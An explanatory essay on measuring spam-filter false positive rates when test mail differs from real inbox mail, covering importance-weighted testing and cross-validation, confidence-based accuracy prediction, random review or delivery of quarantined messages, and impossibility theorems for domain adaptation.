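From 5 to 12 February 2026, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft's notice *EX1227432* (2026) gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule about web links, intended to catch more sophisticated attacks. The notice mentions a rule, not a trained model, so it gives no reason to blame scarce training data. Microsoft may have tested the rule on too few legitimate links of the kind it caught, but the notice does not describe the testing.

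All three errors appeared suddenly and affected many people, who could compare the missing mail with what they had received the week before. The owner of the invented filter could not make that comparison if it had blocked 60 percent of second-language ham from the first day. Cormack notes that users read their quarantine irregularly or never, and that the harm from a lost message depends partly on whether the recipient notices its absence in some other way. If the owner receives 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages a month, about 34 ham messages will be in the quarantine. That is roughly one in thirty of the messages there, so the first ten will usually all be spam.

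## Ways to find errors that the test set cannot show

If the owner of the invented mailbox opened thirty random quarantined messages, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one legitimate message. This check requires somebody to read private mail. Other methods make stronger assumptions but need only unlabelled messages from the inbox, which a program can process without anyone reading them.

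### Weighting the test errors

The earlier spam example illustrates Zadrozny's point that covariate shift affects a test score even when it does not affect the learner. Suppose a filter uses the exact probability of spam for every message. It misclassifies 20 percent of the messages that have both links and the word "offer" or have neither, and 50 percent of those that have only one. Its error rate is 23 percent on the proxy and 33 percent on the target, although no filter could do better on either.

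Multiplying each test error by the message's importance weight corrects this, because the weighted errors equal the target loss on average, by the bias correction theorem. Zadrozny illustrated this with KDD-98, a dataset of charity donors. She kept each donor with a probability of 0.3 if their income was in the lower half of an eight-level scale and 0.9 if it was in the upper half. The overall probability was 0.6, so the weights were 0.6/0.3 = 2 and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The average donation in the full data was 15.62. Richer donors gave more, so over 1,000 random selections the unweighted average was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on 15.62 and varied slightly more. Selection probabilities are seldom known in practice, but Zadrozny set them herself, so the example shows that the correction works when they are known.

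In the invented mailbox, the correct weights for the three kinds of ham (0.84, 3 and 50) raise the expected result of a proxy test from 0.25 percent to the true false positive rate of 3.38 percent. A single test can still be far off, because a sample of 1,000 ham messages from the proxy contains only about one in the second language. The estimate rises by 5 percentage points if the filter blocks that message and stays near 0.4 percent if the filter delivers it. The typical error is 3.9 points, which makes the test about as precise as one on 22 ham messages from the inbox.

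#### Weighted cross-validation

Developers also use test errors to choose a classifier's settings, often by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains on the rest. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, weight each held-out error by w(x). Let hⱼ be the classifier trained on all n examples except example j. Because hⱼ does not depend on example j, the weight cancels the proxy's input frequencies just as it does for a finished classifier:

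E[w(xⱼ) · ℓ(hⱼ(xⱼ), yⱼ)] = E[L_target(hⱼ)].

The average over all j is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss after training on n − 1 examples. The proof works for any learning method, under the same conditions as the bias correction theorem.

Sugiyama and colleagues used weighted cross-validation to choose the power to which they raised the training weights. In a simulated classification task, the best power gave an average test error of 9.0 percent. The powers chosen with weighted cross-validation gave 10.8 percent, and those chosen with ordinary cross-validation gave 13.2 percent. On 14 sets of brain recordings made for controlling a computer by thought, weighted cross-validation did better than ordinary cross-validation on three and equally well on the rest. They acknowledge that an unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be a good basis for the choice.

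Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, reduce this variation by using the fact that the weights average 1 over the whole proxy distribution. If their average in a sample is above 1, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted messages, and the weighted loss is probably too high as well. The adjusted estimate is

(1/n) Σ [wᵢℓᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1)],

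where β sets the size of the adjustment. With the best β, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses.

For the mailbox, the best β is about 0.56, and the typical error falls from 3.9 to 2.6 points. In a sample with no second-language ham, the weights average only 0.95, and the adjustment raises the estimate from 0.4 to 3.1 percent. However, the developer usually has to estimate β from the same sample. Without second-language ham, the estimated β would be about 0.03, too small to make much difference.

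In simulations, Kouw and colleagues looked separately at the tenth of samples with the most variable weights. Ordinary weighted cross-validation chose clearly worse settings on these, while the adjusted version did not. The two methods did about equally well over all the samples.

### Predicting accuracy from confidence or agreement

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own decision. If those probabilities were accurate in the inbox, their average would equal the filter's accuracy there, and we could measure that accuracy without labels. But probabilities that are accurate on the proxy data are often inaccurate on other data.

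*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) predicts a classifier's error rate on new data from how often its confidence falls below a threshold. Suppose a filter misclassifies 2 percent of held-out proxy mail. The developer sets the threshold so that the filter's confidence is below it for 2 percent of those messages, perhaps at 0.7. If the filter's confidence is below 0.7 for 3 percent of the messages in the inbox, the predicted error rate there is 3 percent.

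Another method trains two classifiers on the same data with different random choices, and estimates the error rate as the share of target examples on which they disagree. It can badly underestimate the error if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

Garg and colleagues tested both methods on image collections in which each class contains several kinds of object. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points, first for kinds that were in the training data and then for kinds that were not.

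| Collection | Confidence threshold, familiar kinds | Confidence threshold, new kinds | Disagreement, familiar kinds | Disagreement, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

The confidence threshold was the better method throughout, but both methods were least accurate on new kinds, where a developer most needs a warning. On product reviews, the threshold's predictions were off by only 1.6 points, so it can work well on text.

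*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) offers an explanation for the failures on new subtypes. It found that when classifiers were tested on unfamiliar subtypes, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three image datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all the datasets tested.

In the largest comparison, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied ten label-free methods to 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its scores ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation above 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on two sets of artificially corrupted images. Of the three datasets that tested the models on the subgroup where they performed worst, two had one effective method each and the other had none.

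In one of those three, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data were women. The models classified blond men as not blond, with high confidence. The failure disappeared when Yu and colleagues tried the methods on subgroups without such a misleading association.

The invented mailbox has the same kind of misleading association, between the second language and spam. If the filter catches 95 percent of spam in either language, about 3 percent of the second-language mail it blocks is ham in the proxy, compared with 61 percent in the inbox. A filter whose confidence matched its accuracy on the proxy would be about 97 percent confident, on average, when it blocked second-language mail in the inbox, even though most of those decisions would be wrong. Two filters trained on this proxy would probably agree on many of them.

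*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that calibrating each class separately reduced the average prediction error from 6.64 to 5.81. But ham is a single class, so per-class calibration would still combine second-language ham with the far more common ordinary mail.

A method can also fail because it assumes the wrong kind of shift. In *VX-One* (2026), a study of automated perimeter triage, several methods that assume label shift estimated the share of one class at no more than 4 percent, when the true share was 55.5 percent. The study concludes that the change was not a label shift, so the result does not show that such methods fail when their assumption holds.

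### Reviewing a random sample of blocked mail

Labeling a few messages from the inbox can reveal errors that testing on thousands of proxy messages misses. Suppose the invented filter handles 100,000 messages, half of them ham, for users whose mail has the same make-up as the invented mailbox. The filter catches 95 percent of the spam and blocks 3.38 percent of the ham.

| | Delivered | Blocked |
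|---|---|---|
| Ham | 48,310 | 1,690 |
| Spam | 2,500 | 47,500 |

Ham makes up 1,690 of the 49,190 blocked messages, or 3.4 percent. A random sample of 500 from the quarantine should contain about 17 ham messages, 15 of them in the second language. If the false positive rate were 0.25 percent, as the proxy test indicates, the sample would contain only one or two. Even a random sample of 100 would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one ham message.

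To turn the count into a false positive rate, the developer also needs to know how much ham the filter delivered, which they can estimate from a second random sample. If the filter delivered about 48,310 ham messages, finding 17 ham messages in 500 means the rate is between about 2.0 and 5.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This interval is wide, but it excludes the rate estimated from the proxy data.

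The sample has to be random. Reviewing the blocked messages with the lowest spam scores would probably find more ham for the same effort, but it would miss ham with high spam scores.

#### Sampling by language or sender

If the developer suspects a problem with some kind of mail, sampling that kind separately is more efficient. Of the 49,190 blocked messages, 2,450 are in the second language. If reviewers read 250 of these and 250 of the other 46,740, they should find about 153 ham messages in the first group and one in the second.

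Each reviewed second-language message represents 9.8 blocked messages, and each of the others represents 187, so the counts must be multiplied by these numbers before they are added. The total is again about 1,690 ham messages. Adding the counts without weighting them would give 154 out of 500, a misleading estimate that 31 percent of the quarantine is ham. The typical error of the weighted estimate is about 200 messages, compared with 400 for a simple random sample of 500.

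Developers could group mail by type of sender in the same way, for example separating banks, shops and people who have never written before. They must take a random sample from every group, because the total will omit the errors in any group they skip. Grouping by the wrong feature does not bias the estimate, but it may save little work.

#### Making each label count for more

A program can help by predicting the label of every blocked message. Suppose it labels 1,200 of the 49,190 as ham. Among the 500 that people reviewed, it labeled 12 as ham and the reviewers labeled 17, so its count was too low by 5, or 1 percent of the sample. Adding 1 percent of 49,190 to its total gives about 1,690. This estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, but it is more precise than an estimate from the reviewers' count alone only if the predictions are reasonably good. *Generalized Prediction-Powered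 Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops such estimates for the false positive rate, recall and the AUC, and extends the approach to covariate shift.

Comparing two filters takes fewer labels, because only the messages on which they disagree affect which is better. Cormack and Lynam's paired tests use only these messages. If two filters disagreed on 20 ham messages and one of them had blocked 19, the probability of a split at least that lopsided between equally good filters would be about 4 in 100,000. A developer choosing between the invented filter and the alternative that did worse on the proxy could discover the mistake this way, provided the messages came from the inbox.

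### Delivering some blocked mail at random

Instead of sending people to the quarantine, a provider can deliver each blocked message with a small probability q, as in apple tasting, and record q. Each message delivered this way then represents 1/q blocked ones. Zadrozny's example uses the same weighting, but here the provider sets the selection probability and therefore knows it exactly. Because the choice is random, it cannot depend on a message's label, even if the filter's inputs omit information related to the label.

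With q = 1 percent, the provider would deliver about 492 of the 49,190 blocked messages, including 17 ham. Weighting each of the 17 by 100 gives an estimate of 1,700 blocked ham messages. The provider can also add the labeled messages to the training set, with the same weights, to reduce the one-sided feedback that keeps some kinds of ham scarce.

The provider can vary q for different kinds of mail as long as it records each value. Delivering 10 percent of the blocked second-language mail and 0.5 percent of the rest would release about the same number of messages in total. About 150 of them would be second-language ham, each with a weight of 10. If the provider sets q to zero for some kind of mail, such as messages with suspicious attachments, it learns nothing from this method about errors on that kind.

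#### Harm, privacy and silence

In the example, random delivery would put 475 more spam messages in users' inboxes, on top of the 2,500 that already get through. Some may be phishing, and a single successful attack can do more harm than losing many newsletters. Disabling links and attachments would reduce the danger. Extra spam can also hide ham. The man whose mail Cormack and Lynam studied began using a filter after overlooking two important messages that arrived among bursts of spam.

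A quarantine review avoids this exposure, but an outside reviewer who reads 500 blocked messages will read about 17 legitimate ones, which may include bank notices or letters from family. The provider can instead ask users to review their own mail, as Hotmail did with its volunteers. However, volunteers' mail may differ from the mail of people who decline, which would be another case of sample selection bias.

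Relying on users to report mistakes introduces a further bias, because many mistakes go unreported. If users found and reported only one in ten of the 1,690 blocked ham messages, the estimated false positive rate would be about 0.35 percent, close to the proxy's misleading figure. Unreported spam in the randomly delivered mail would instead make the estimate too high. If users reported 80 percent of the 475 spam messages and the provider counted the other 95 as ham, the estimated false positive rate would be almost 19 percent.

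Even a careful user can miss mistakes. In Cormack and Lynam's study, the owner of the mail regularly checked his inbox and spam folder and reported the errors he found. The researchers then checked his labels against several filters' decisions, as TREC's organisers did, and revised the labels five times before they stopped changing. A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring an explicit answer, spam or ham, for every message in a random sample.

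### When nothing from the inbox is available

Suppose the proxy contains no second-language mail, and the developer has no messages from the target. Suppose also that there are two inboxes in which 5 percent of the mail is in the second language. That mail is all ham in the first inbox and all spam in the second. The remaining mail is the same in both and matches the proxy.

A filter that blocks a share b of the second-language mail misclassifies b of that mail in the first inbox and 1 − b in the second. These shares add up to 1, so the filter misclassifies at least half of the second-language mail in at least one inbox. Everything the developer can observe is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the proxy must give the same error estimate for both inboxes, even when their true error rates are very different.

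Unlabelled messages from the inbox would show that second-language mail exists, but not whether it is ham. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010), which mentions spam detectors trained on other people's mail as an example, proves a general result of this kind. The learner receives labelled proxy examples and unlabelled target examples. The two sets of inputs alternate along a line like odd and even numbers, so close together that simple classifiers can barely distinguish the two distributions. Because no input occurs in both, covariate shift holds whatever labels the target examples have. For any learning method, there is a labelling of the target for which its error is at least one half in at least half of all samples.

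Ben-David and colleagues also show that weighting can help in one case and do great harm in another that looks the same. In a version of their example with mail, the proxy contains messages of every length from 0 to 100 lines. Messages from 85 to 95 lines are spam, and the rest are ham. The filter can only block all messages above a single cutoff length. The best cutoff on the proxy is 85 lines, with an error of 5 percent.

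The target contains only messages longer than 95 lines. If they are ham, as in the proxy, the unweighted filter blocks them all, while the weighted filter correctly delivers them. If they are spam, the unweighted filter is right to block them, and the weighted filter misclassifies every one. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the developer cannot detect the violation using unlabelled mail.

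Learning from the proxy is possible when the proxy and target inputs are similar, as measured by the classifiers under consideration, and at least one of those classifiers does well on both distributions. Neither condition is enough alone, even under covariate shift. The first can be tested with unlabelled target mail, but testing the second requires target labels or an assumption about them.

Garg and colleagues prove the corresponding result for measuring accuracy. A developer who knows the full proxy distribution and the target's input frequencies still cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target without an assumption that fixes P(y|x) there. In the earlier example, where 68 percent of new messages contain links, a filter that blocks every message with a link has an estimated false positive rate of 20 percent if we assume label shift and 35 percent if we assume covariate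 shift.

A shift can leave the input frequencies unchanged, so that unlabelled data contain no sign of it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example where only the labels change, becoming less predictable. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, without restrictions on the shift, unlabelled inputs are not enough to certify how reliable a classifier is on each class. A labelled sample from the target makes it possible to certify this reliability.

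Stronger assumptions can make unlabelled mail useful, though sometimes only in very large amounts. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, most of the examples can be unlabelled and drawn from the target.

A user may be able to supply a simpler assumption without sharing any mail. Suppose the owner of the invented mailbox says that 80 percent of the ham is ordinary mail, 15 percent is newsletters and receipts, and 5 percent is in a second language. If the filter's error rates on the first two kinds are the same as in the proxy, they contribute 0.38 percentage points to the false positive rate. The second language contributes between 0 and 5 points, so the rate lies between 0.38 and 5.38 percent. Without any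 limit on the share of unfamiliar mail, the upper bound would be 100 percent.
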